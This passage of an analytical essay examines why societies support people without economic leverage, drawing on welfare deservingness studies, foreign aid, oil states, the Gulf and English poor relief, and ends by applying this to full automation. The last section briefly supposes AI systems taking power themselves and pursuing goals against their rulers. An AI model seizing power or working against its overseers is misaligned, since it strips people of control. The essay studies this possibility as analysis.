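| Control | Is he responsible for his situation? | No, at least at first |
| Attitude | Is he grateful and cooperative? | Perhaps not, if he is angry about losing his job |
| Reciprocity | Has he contributed, or is he trying to? | He has worked, but there may be no job for him to look for |
| Identity | Is he one of us? | Usually, if he is a citizen |
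| Need | Can he manage without help? | This depends on his savings and family |

Van Oorschot compared surveys from across Europe and found that people in every country ranked groups in much the same order by how much they deserved help. The old came first, followed by the sick and disabled, the unemployed and finally immigrants. The old have contributed and can't help ageing, while many voters suspect the unemployed could find work if they tried. The ranking fits Britain's decision in 2025 to spare people with severe lifelong conditions from benefit cuts.

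The criteria don't count equally. Reeskens and van der Meer (2019) described imaginary claimants to 23,000 Dutch people and asked how much unemployment benefit each should get. Support fell most for claimants who made little effort to find work, were to blame for losing their jobs or were of foreign origin. Immigrants who looked hard for work and weren't to blame for losing their jobs still received less support than natives in the same position.

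In *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot listened to groups discussing welfare in three countries. The participants talked about control, reciprocity and need, but not about attitude or identity. Identity may have mattered less to them than to the Dutch respondents, or they may have preferred not to say in front of others that they would give a foreigner less. If the second explanation is right, a norm improves how people talk about immigrants but does little to increase the benefits they would vote to give them.

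The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argues that people evolved to make these judgements, noticing whether someone in need is unlucky or lazy and responding with sympathy or anger. In his account, anyone in a small group of hunter-gatherers could fall ill or fail to find food. Sharing with an unlucky neighbour made sense because he would probably return the favour, but sharing with someone who never made an effort was a waste. *The deserving and the undeserving* (Fink et al., 2023) gives the modern example of a middle-aged woman whose employer goes bankrupt and a young man who leaves a job because he doesn't like it.

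Lene Aarøe and Petersen tested this idea in Denmark and the United States in 2014. When people knew nothing about a man on welfare, Danes were more supportive than Americans. When they learned that he was lazy, or that he had been unlucky and wanted to work, the difference between the countries almost disappeared. This suggests that Danes and Americans have similar instincts but different assumptions about who is on welfare. It is harder to establish how our ancestors shared food, and a culture could teach people to distinguish bad luck from laziness without an evolved instinct.

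If Petersen is right, people once benefited from helping the unlucky, but they now feel the same sympathy for those who can never repay them. A man paralysed from birth isn't lazy, so people want to help him even though he will not return the favour. A motive can outlast the conditions that produced it, whereas the long-run version of the dependence thesis assumes that concern for others fades when they stop being useful. If the motive depends on culture, nobody knows how long it can outlast those conditions.

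The public would probably see people who lost their jobs to automation as more deserving of help than today's unemployed at first, and perhaps almost as deserving as the sick. They would have worked and paid tax, and nobody could blame them for losing their jobs. Many governments were generous to similar workers when they closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Britain paid 80% of the wages of employees who had to stay at home, up to £2,500 a month. But that support was temporary, and the governments expected the workers to return to their jobs.

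The ranking could get worse later. If machines had taken half of all jobs, people still working might think that the others should have retrained or tried harder. The Dutch results suggest that this suspicion would greatly reduce support. If nobody could find work, blaming people for not having a job would make little sense. But by then some adults would never have worked, so they could not point to past contributions as pensioners can. Immigrants would probably get less sympathy than citizens at every stage.

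### What an elite prefers

The public's sympathies may not matter much if the people in power don't share them. In 2015 Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits published an experiment on the preferences of Yale law students, a group that produces many of America's politicians and judges. The students divided real money with a stranger, and the researchers varied how much the stranger received for each dollar a student gave up. If a student has $10 and the stranger receives 50 cents per dollar, a student who wants equality will give up $6.67, leaving each with $3.33, while one who wants the largest total will give nothing. If the stranger receives $2 per dollar, a student who wants the largest total will give up everything, while a selfish one will still give nothing. Boston University reports that the Yale students favoured efficiency (a larger total) over equality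 by four to one, while American adults were about evenly divided. The Yale students were also less fair-minded, meaning they put more weight on their own payoff than on the stranger's, according to the abstract in MindBlog's *The wealthy are different from you and me* (2015).

Most of these students were Democrats, according to ABA Journal's *Study of Yale law students helps explain economic inequality, authors say*, so their party's support for redistribution is weak evidence of how they handle money themselves. The preference for efficiency also appeared among Berkeley undergraduates and among Americans with graduate degrees and incomes above $100,000, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. Choices in these games seem to reflect real preferences, although a game with small stakes can't show how someone would run a country. The Yale students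 who cared more about equality were more likely to take jobs at nonprofits, and Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, found that the same measure predicted ordinary people's political choices. Powerful people who think like the Yale students might be generous when help is cheap and does a lot of good, but reluctant to pay $100,000 a year for one disabled man's care.

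### Foreign aid

People in poor countries have little leverage over the governments of rich ones. They don't vote or pay tax there, and most live far away. In *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993), the political scientist David Lumsdaine argued that rich countries gave them aid mainly for moral reasons. Countries that spent more on their own poor also tended to give more abroad, which is hard to explain if aid was only a tool of foreign policy.

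In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that donors' interests had a large effect on where aid went. Former colonies and countries that voted with the donor at the United Nations got more. The United States gave heavily to Egypt and Israel, and France favoured its former colonies, while the Nordic countries responded more to poverty. These findings are more compatible with Lumsdaine's view than they seem, since a country might have an aid budget because its voters care about poverty, while its diplomats spend part of the money on allies. But aid also fell for several years after the Cold War, when rich countries had less need of allies, so strategy probably affected the size of the budgets too.

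Aid has recently fallen much faster. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, 23.1% less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. This was the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the decline. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (June 2026) forecast a further fall of 6.9%, to the lowest level since 2014. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) still used that forecast in late November.

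Aid cost donors little even before these cuts. In 2025 it came to 0.26% of their national income. Britain gave up more than three times as large a share to suppress the slave trade, even if Kaufmann and Pape's estimate is twice the true figure. Voters may think aid costs far more than it does. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, Americans have guessed on average that it takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it has usually taken about 1%.

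The donors could have afforded to continue. According to the OECD, aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 if they had kept giving the same share of their income. The OECD attributes the cuts to pressure on budgets, higher defence spending and a preference for spending at home. We would expect such cuts if many voters and politicians care about distant people, but only a little. Norway has no more to gain from poor countries than other donors do, but it still gives about 1% of its income, so a country's beliefs and norms seem to make a large difference.

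The poorest countries did worse than average. Direct aid from donor governments to the countries the United Nations classes as least developed fell by 25.8% in 2025, and the OECD expects another fall of 10.9% in 2026. Aid to control malaria could be up to 60% lower in 2026 than in 2024. Ukraine, which has far fewer people, received $44.9 billion from the donors and the European Union in 2025, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries together. About $20 billion of the aid to Ukraine came from a special loan scheme, without which Ukraine would have received slightly less than those countries. Other European countries also have a selfish reason to help Ukraine, because it is fighting an army they fear.

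Some governments also give for selfish reasons. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* reports that Italy has kept its aid steady partly to manage migration. This gives poor countries a little leverage, because Italy wants their help in keeping migrants away. Such aid offers less to people too poor or too far away to migrate.

### Farm animals

Farm animals have even less leverage than people in poor countries. Yet in 2018 about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which sets minimum space for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. A breeding pig must have at least 24 square feet, and hens can't be kept in cages. The law applies to eggs and meat sold in California even if the animals were raised in another state. Pork producers challenged it, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

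The ballot was secret, so fear of disapproval can't easily explain the result. Some voters may have worried about food safety, which the measure also mentioned, but its main purpose was to reduce cruelty. Altruism or sincere belief looks like the best explanation.

But a vote is a cheap way to help. Suppose that a woman expects the law to add $50 a year to her grocery bill and thinks there is one chance in a million that her vote will decide the result. Voting for the law then costs her, on average, less than a hundredth of a cent a year. If she buys cage-free eggs, she pays the whole extra cost herself. In 2018 fewer than one in five American laying hens lived outside cages, although shoppers could already pay more for cage-free eggs. Someone can consistently vote for the law and still buy ordinary eggs, because a shopper who pays more helps only a few hens, while a law helps millions and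 makes everyone share the cost. Voters did end up paying for the law, as early estimates found that the pork it covered became about 20% more expensive in California.

Voters have been much less willing to support larger changes. In 2022 almost 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive animal farming over 25 years and restrict imports. In 2024 about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms. Many residents worked in farming or knew someone who did, so the costs were easy to see.

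Proposition 12 also affects only a small part of the industry. The world slaughters more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and most are chickens raised for meat, which the law does not cover. More than nine billion of these chickens die each year in the United States, nearly all of them raised on intensive farms. People often sympathize with these animals, but few will give up cheap chicken for them.

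Beliefs also determine which animals people protect. In 1998 Californians voted to ban the slaughter of horses for human food, while the slaughter of pigs continued. Neither animal can bargain with the state, but Californians had come to think of horses as companions. Protecting them also meant giving up almost nothing, because hardly any Californians wanted to eat horse meat.

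## Rulers who depend little on their people

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the long-run version of the dependence thesis, which says that norms protect people without leverage only while the institution depends on the population at large. A *rentier state* gets its income mainly from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. An oilfield employs few workers for the money it earns, and most of its customers live abroad, so a ruler can grow rich even if hardly anyone else in the country produces anything.

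### Neglect or generosity

Political scientists who assume that such a ruler is selfish have made opposite predictions about how he will treat his people. Some expect neglect, because a ruler who lives on oil gets little tax back from spending on schools and clinics, and because healthy, educated people are better at organising against him. Others expect generosity, because a ruler with plenty of money can use free services to keep people quiet.

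Eibl and Hertog (2023) give an example of each outcome in *From Rents to Welfare*. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. The table shows deaths of young children per thousand live births.

| Country | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
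| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The comparison is inexact. Eibl and Hertog call the Omani figures child mortality, which normally means deaths before age five, and the other figures infant mortality, or deaths before age one. The figures for Equatorial Guinea are so high that they probably also cover the first five years. Oman also had a long head start, since it began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea had very little oil before the 1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had been rich in oil for more than a decade, and its young children were still more likely to die than those in the average country of a much poorer region.

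### Why Oman built schools

Oman's government went from neglecting its people to treating them generously within a few years. Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled when the oil money began to arrive, spent little of it on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

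A revolt began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to take over the whole country. Many of their followers had gone hungry while neighbouring states grew rich. In 1970 a second group attacked the army in the north, and that July the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. He also spent more on the army, since oil income was rising fast enough to pay for both. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

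Eibl and Hertog base this account largely on confidential British records, according to which Qaboos thought rapid development was essential to the country's stability. His father had faced the same rebels with the same oil and reached the opposite conclusion, so a threat does not guarantee that a ruler will respond by building schools. But the father lost his throne, which fits the dependence thesis if the mechanism is selection, where rulers who ignore a threat are replaced by rulers who respond to it.

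The new clinics also treated people who posed no threat to anyone, such as babies. The sultan could not easily win over parents without helping their children.

### Threats in other oil states

Eibl and Hertog then tested whether Oman was typical. They looked for countries where a mass movement outside normal politics seriously threatened the regime, and separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to break away. They estimated what would have happened in each country without the threat by using countries that had followed a similar path until then but faced no such movement.

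In oil-rich countries where a movement tried to take over the government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than this estimate over the next 15 years. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. In countries with little oil, similar threats had no clear effect on secondary enrolment, probably because a poor government has to choose between paying for soldiers and paying for teachers. Separatist movements in oil-rich countries also had no clear effect on secondary enrolment. People who want their own country are hard to win over with better schools, so governments mostly fight them.

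The enrolment result is based on only nine countries. The effect also appears only for left-wing movements, which usually demand that the government share the country's wealth, and not for religious or fascist ones. Governments became more repressive in every group of countries, including those where school enrolment rose.

These rulers had little need for their people's taxes or labour, yet they did more for their people when they feared losing power. This strongly supports the political half of the dependence thesis and shows that people can have leverage without being economically useful. Like the studies of voting, however, this evidence measures how much more rulers do when people have more leverage, not how much they do when people have none. Eibl and Hertog expect an oil ruler who faces no threat to keep most of the money for himself, but their method could not test whether such rulers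 do less for their people than rulers without oil.

A threatened ruler may also have reason to give generously or not at all. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it.

### Three objections to relying on revolt

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine discuss these findings because AI could give governments an income like oil revenue. They think Oman's example offers little comfort, for three reasons.

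The first objection is that the threat of revolt does not remove the ruler's incentive to neglect people, but only outweighs it for a time. This is true, but elections work in much the same way. A politician who builds a clinic to win votes may still prefer to spend the money on her friends. The important question is how long the pressure on the ruler or politician lasts.

Their second objection is that a ruler who has bought off his people can return to repression once the danger has passed. Oman is evidence against this. The left-wing movements had practically disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government was still providing generous services more than forty years later. Eibl and Hertog argue that such programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents something to unite around. In 2011, when revolts spread through the Arab world and Omanis protested over jobs and corruption,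 Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs and a monthly payment to job seekers. He seems to have thought his people could still cause trouble.

The third objection, that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make revolt hopeless, is therefore the most serious. If it is right, a ruler could cut services without fearing the opposition that now protects those services. Oman's rulers have never been in that position, so their record doesn't show what a ruler would do in it. Drago and Laine conclude that autocracies would neglect their people and that only democracies are likely to avoid this.

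### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Democracy offers less protection if a large income from outside the population also weakens democracy. Many studies have linked oil to autocracy, but autocratic countries with oil may differ from democratic countries without it in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 had no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no "resource curse".

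Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers.

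Andersen and Ross also point out that tracking only oil states can't show how oil affected them. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises by 10 points over thirty years while the scores of similar countries without oil rise by 30. Someone who looks only at the oil state will conclude that oil did no harm, although the country might have gained 20 more points without it.

The timing fits the dependence thesis, since oil began to matter for democracy only when rulers started to receive the money themselves. But most of the world's largest producers per person are in the Middle East and North Africa, and Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in that region. In a separate article, *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, they argue that oil helped to determine which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became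 separate countries. A small emirate with oil could become a state under its ruling family, while a similar one without oil was more likely to be absorbed by a larger neighbour and so be missing from the data. The surviving countries therefore make oil and monarchy look more closely connected than they are. When Waldner and Smith correct for this, oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last.

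Ross (2015) reviewed the research before these criticisms appeared and judged that there was robust evidence that oil makes autocracies more durable. Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weaker than the evidence that it protects autocrats. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

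### Norway and Alaska

Norway discovered its first large oilfield in 1969, after more than sixty years as a stable, independent democracy. It saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Governments are supposed to spend only the fund's expected return. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries could easily copy this, because Norway already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil.

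Norwegians also kept much of their leverage. Only about 30% of state revenue comes from oil, so the government still needs people to work and pay tax. Voters can also remove it. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall well, but we can learn little from it about a government that needs nothing from its people.

Alaska depended much more heavily on oil. It became a US state in 1959, with a constitution and an elected legislature. Oil companies found the huge Prudhoe Bay field there in 1968. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. In 1980 the legislature abolished the state income tax.

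The legislature also decided to pay residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. It first planned to pay longer-term residents more, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newcomers unfairly. Alaska then paid every eligible resident $1,000. A baby or a woman with a severe intellectual disability gets as much as an oil engineer. The state withholds the dividend from people imprisoned for serious crimes, but this looks more like a judgement about who deserves the money than a response to leverage.

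The dividend has been less secure than the fund. The state constitution protects the money in the fund and can't be changed without a popular vote, but only an ordinary law governs the dividend. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Politicians have argued about the amount ever since, because a larger dividend leaves less for schools and other services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, but worth less than a third as much after inflation. Alaskans can vote, and many are very attached to the dividend, but the state still shrank it when money was short.

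### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the best test of whether economic usefulness brings good treatment. Close to nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and they do nearly all the work in private companies. They build the roads, drive the taxis and look after the children. Most employed citizens work for the state, often in jobs that exist partly to give them an income.

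Governments serve citizens better than foreigners, even though the foreigners are more useful to them. Citizens get free schooling and health care, cheap electricity, generous pensions and help with housing, and they pay no income tax. Governments provide much less to low-paid migrants and usually expect them to leave when their jobs end. Qatar introduced a minimum wage for all workers in 2021, but set it at 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. Most migrants still earn more than they could at home, which is why they come.

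The migrants are useful but have little leverage. Employers can recruit replacements from South Asia or Africa, and governments can deport anyone who causes trouble. In August 2022, a few months before Qatar hosted the football World Cup, at least 60 workers protested in Doha over unpaid wages. The authorities detained some and deported others. Like the treatment of enslaved workers, this is evidence against any version of the dependence thesis in which being needed is enough to secure good treatment.

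Migrants do better when someone can withhold their labour. In 2018 the Philippines stopped its citizens from taking new jobs in Kuwait after a series of abuses and the murder of a domestic worker, Joanna Demafelis. Within months Kuwait signed an agreement that, among other protections, barred employers from taking Filipino workers' passports. The workers were no more useful than before, but their government had shown that it could stop supplying them. This indirect leverage fits the marginal version of the thesis well.

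It is harder to explain why citizens get so much. Eibl observes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East and North Africa* that all the Gulf regimes with plentiful oil and few workers built generous welfare systems, while regimes in the region with more workers varied. Fear of revolt explains fairly well when rulers expanded welfare. Eibl and Hertog find that other Gulf rulers also expanded services when they faced threats after the Second World War, including in countries without a colonial power or a palace coup. In 2011 Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits as protests spread through the region.

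But fear of disorder doesn't explain why the benefits stop at citizens, since migrants outnumber citizens in several of these countries and could also cause disorder. Governments exclude migrants partly because they can send them home and partly because including them would cost too much. A ruler with $10 billion a year to spend can give 300,000 citizens $10,000 each for $3 billion. Giving the same amount to 2.7 million migrants as well would raise the total to $30 billion.

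Kinship only partly explains why these rulers provide for their citizens. Ruling families do look after their relatives and allied tribes, but citizens of other tribes and religious sects also receive benefits. Nor is shared ancestry enough to secure those benefits. Many of Kuwait's Bidoon, a stateless group of around 100,000 people, belong to the same tribes as citizens, but many of their families never registered as citizens before independence in 1961. The Bidoon used to receive many of the same services as citizens and made up much of the lower ranks of the army. In the mid-1980s, the government began to treat them as illegal residents and withdrew most of these services, even though it still relied on them as soldiers.

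Legitimacy and norms explain the boundary better. Gulf rulers claim the right to rule partly because they share the country's wealth with its people, and citizens have come to believe the state owes them their benefits. The law defines who is a citizen, but since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. A norm that protects every citizen gives people much less security if the ruler can decide who is a citizen.

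The Gulf is therefore moderate evidence against the long-run version of the thesis. For half a century or more, governments there have provided generously for people whose work and taxes they hardly need. But throughout that time they have depended on those people politically, because they need them to accept their rule and serve in their security forces.

### Poor relief before workers could vote

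England has a much older record of supporting people with few political rights. A 1601 law required every parish to tax its property holders to support people who could not support themselves. The economic historian Peter Lindert estimates in *Growing Public* (2004) that poor relief cost about 1% of national income around 1750 and 2.7% around 1820, more than most of Europe spent. In 1802–03 about one person in nine received some help, and hardly any of these recipients could vote.

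The economic historian George Boyer argues in *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990) that parish relief rose partly because employers found it useful. Grain farmers in the south and east needed many labourers at harvest and few in winter. If a farmer dismissed his workers each autumn and they had nothing to live on, they might move to London or a factory town and not return. Relief kept them nearby, and other taxpayers shared the cost.

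Suppose a farmer has ten labourers who each need 10 shillings a week, and he has no useful work for them during 12 weeks of winter. Keeping them on would cost him £60. If he dismisses them and pays half of the parish's poor tax, supporting them costs him £30, and shopkeepers and farmers who employ nobody pay the rest. Large farmers often controlled the parish meetings that set the tax. Boyer found that parishes spent more on relief where grain farming made work seasonal and where farmers who hired labour had more political power.

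The labourers had some leverage because they could leave, so their relief fits the dependence thesis. But roughly one in six of the people on relief in 1802–03 was over 60 or unable to work because of a disability, and farmers did not need them back for the harvest. The duty to support such people was by then two centuries old. Fear of disorder after the terrible harvests of the 1590s and a belief in Christian charity both contributed to the original law. Farmers' interests explain why and where spending rose, but not why the old and disabled had a claim to relief.

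The threat of revolt helped English labourers less than it helped Omanis. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm workers across southern England burned barns and smashed threshing machines. Courts had 19 people executed and sent about 500 to Australia. Some farmers raised wages, but in 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law intended to make relief so unpleasant that only desperate people would ask for it. Spending on relief fell to just over 1% of national income by the early 1840s.

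Lindert connects the cut in poor relief to the middle-class men who had gained the vote in 1832. They paid the poor tax, and those in towns gained little from keeping spare labourers in the countryside. More democracy made life harder for the poorest because it gave power to the group just above them. In 1867 many working men in towns got the vote, but between 1871 and 1876 the number of people receiving relief outside the workhouse fell by about a third. Until 1918, a man who accepted relief usually lost his vote, so the people who needed help most still could not vote for it.

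The new law was harsh but did not abolish relief. It kept old and disabled people alive in workhouses or with small payments at home, although Parliament could have left them to private charity, as some economists wanted. This suggests that people without leverage can expect much more than nothing, but far less than what most people would call good treatment.

### Norms that a society can afford

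Defenders of the long-run version can also appeal to competition, since states weakened by their norms may eventually lose to rivals without them. The historian Ian Morris makes a broad version of this argument in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). As *The Intelligence Curse* summarises it, almost all farming societies became hierarchical and dominated by men, whatever their earlier values, because such societies did better at farming. Industrial societies did better with educated workers, prosperous consumers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs, so their values changed again.

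MacInnes and colleagues state the argument more exactly in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). A state can't choose freely among the societies its technology makes possible, because some would be too weak to survive war and competition. A new technology can therefore make people worse off even if it also makes a better society possible. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small groups of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers could arm many more ordinary men. Power then spread more widely and inequality fell.

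In an invented example that shows what the argument requires, each society has one score for how well its people live and another for how strong it is against rivals.

| Society | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C, possible after a new invention | 2 | 12 |
| D, possible after the same invention | 10 | 7 |

Suppose a society survives if its strength is within 2 points of the strongest. Before the invention, A and B can both survive. Afterwards C is the strongest, survival requires a strength of at least 10, and only C survives, even though D would be the best place to live. But if a society can survive while 6 points behind, all four can last. The argument therefore depends on how far a state can fall behind the strongest and still survive, which varies with its neighbours, allies and weapons.

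Conquest has removed very few states since 1945, and some weak ones have had powerful protectors. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962, and Oman only in 1970. Industrial competition was supposed to have made slavery obsolete, but both states kept it because they had oil or British protection and didn't need to match Europe's productivity. Freedom from competition can also preserve generous norms. Britain could sustain its long campaign against the slave trade partly because no other navy could challenge it.

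The argument explains broad changes over centuries better than it explains particular decisions. England's poor relief peaked during and just after the wars with France, when competition was most dangerous, and Parliament cut it in 1834, after nearly twenty years without a major European war. South Korea faces an armed enemy less than an hour's drive from its capital. It nevertheless extended health insurance to its whole population in 1989, two years after mass protests won free presidential elections, and introduced a pension for severely disabled people on low incomes in 2010, after North Korea had tested nuclear weapons. Health insurance may make a country stronger by keeping its workers healthy, but the disability pension is hard to explain that way.

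A defender of the argument can answer that the pension was cheap, or that competition has not yet had time to remove it. A fair test would compare equally rich states that face different levels of danger, to see whether the more threatened ones spend less on people who will never work. If they had spent just as much for several generations, that would be strong evidence against the argument. South Korea is only one case against it, so it can't settle the question.

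A rough calculation suggests how long a norm of supporting people who contribute nothing might last. Suppose two states each have an income of 100. One spends 1 on such people, while the other invests that money at a return of 10%. The second state grows about 0.1 percentage points faster each year, and after 50 years it is only 5% richer. If the first state spends 10 instead, its rival grows a full point faster and ends up 64% richer. A country can therefore support a small number of people who do no work for a very long time before a rival gains much by neglecting its own. Supporting a whole population that does no work could cost a far larger share of its income. Neither the Gulf monarchies nor the English parishes had to do that without relying on someone else's labour.

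## What each explanation implies for AI systems that need nothing from people

AI could take over the work that migrants do in the Gulf. Everyone could then live much as Qatari citizens do, on the proceeds of work they don't do themselves. Whether they would depends partly on who holds power. People might still hold office and own the companies while AI systems do the work. Or the AI systems might hold power themselves, because people gave it to them or because they took it. An explanation that relies on rulers having families or growing old may work for a president but fail for an AI system, which has no family and need not age.

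The table assumes in both cases that nobody needs people's labour, taxes or military service.

| Explanation | People hold office and own capital | AI systems hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance motive | Works for ordinary voters, if their votes still count; the rich can insure themselves | Fails for a system that never retires; might work for one that expects newer systems to overtake it |
| Relatives | Leaders still have families, but can support them privately | Fails, unless the systems are copies of human minds |
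| Law | Works while rivals take turns in office or officials can refuse unlawful orders | Works only if the systems rely on the same law among themselves |
| Legitimacy | Weaker, because machines that police and fight don't have to believe in the ruler | Probably fails, unless people can still obstruct the systems |
| Altruism | Works as it does now, and helping may cost less | Works only if the systems care about people |
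| Norms | Work at first, but may change | Work only if the systems hold them and penalise breaches |

### When people still rule

After full automation, voters without capital would have more reason than today to want government support, but a president or company director could pay for her own nurses. The insurance motive would therefore protect people only if the government still had to listen to voters.

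Leaders' ties to their families wouldn't protect many people either. Suppose 1,000 people control the leading governments and AI companies, and each cares about 150 relatives and friends. Together they would look after 150,000 people, about one in every 55,000 people in the world, and they could do it with their own money. Senator Weicker's concern for his disabled son may have helped other disabled people because he tried to change the law for everyone. A leader who controlled a fortune in machines could buy her son what he needed without changing the law.

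So much depends on whether elections would still bind governments. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that they might not. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. He explains the change with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they fear voters less and crowds more. Industry had both effects. Voters can break up a landowner's estate fairly easily, but dividing a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from public schools. Crowds became more threatening because people in cities can gather quickly and mass armies arm ordinary men.

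Garfinkel expects full automation to undo these changes. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since most voters would live on state benefits and want larger ones, and nobody could claim that the rich had earned their wealth by working. He put the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than do today, if people and states still exist then.

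That figure is hard to justify. One reader objected that Garfinkel says long social trends often reverse but gives no statistics, so "often" could mean as little as 5% of the time. His theory is also better at explaining why elites grant the vote than whether they can take it back. Oil similarly makes rulers less dependent on their people, and it seems to have done more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. But every oil state has still had an army of soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

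Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, use the same theory to defend democracy. According to the theory, poor people can threaten revolt only in some years, so when a rich elite under threat promises them money, they don't believe it will keep paying once the threat passes. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable because they can enforce it later. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would lose this reason to redistribute if revolt became impossible. They doubt that revolt will become impossible, because new technology may give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons and AI systems may have goals that conflict with their rulers'. Poor AI systems might even want redistribution.

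These are weak grounds for comfort. The threatened governments that Eibl and Hertog studied generally became more repressive, even where they also built schools. A government whose citizens could make terrible weapons would have a strong reason to watch them all. AI systems that wanted redistribution would presumably want it for themselves.

### Owning the machines

People who own capital wouldn't need wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems earn wages, competition between millions of easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax whatever was left at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar point on Econlib by asking whether anyone should feel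 bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars.

Most people are not majority shareholders of anything, and Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of giving everyone else a share. They rank them by how much control people would have over the machines that support them:

- Charity from the owners would give people no control.
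- A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government, would give them only the control they have as voters.
- A public fund that owns shares, like Alaska's, would also let the state influence companies as a shareholder, wherever those companies moved.
- Universal basic capital would give each citizen shares of her own, with votes and dividends that didn't pass through the state.
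- In the most extreme version, each citizen would also have a switch that could shut down or destroy some of the equipment.

The switch would give people without jobs something like the power to strike. It would restore the leverage that automation had removed, so someone who accepts the dependence thesis should find it attractive. Trammell and Ho warn that switches on vital equipment could be immensely dangerous. A government with automated police could also confiscate the switches, along with the shares, so people would need a way to defend this leverage.

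Trammell and Ho think the demand for such guarantees may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many old and disabled people whose labour has little market value. They suggest that rich taxpayers sustain this support by enforcing the rules on one another. Their taxes fund the courts that punish anyone who cheats, and each keeps paying because he would be punished too if he stopped. In theory, robot owners could do the same without a state. Each would cooperate only with owners who gave money to non-owners, so an owner who refused to give would lose the others' cooperation.

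The recipients need no leverage in such an arrangement because the owners have leverage over each other. But this doesn't explain why the owners would settle on this rule, since they could equally well punish anyone who spent money on the poor. Trammell and Ho note that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the arrangement, and that nobody they know of proposes relying on it. The norms that owners inherit from the present would matter a great deal because they might decide which rule the owners start with.

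### A payer who never retires

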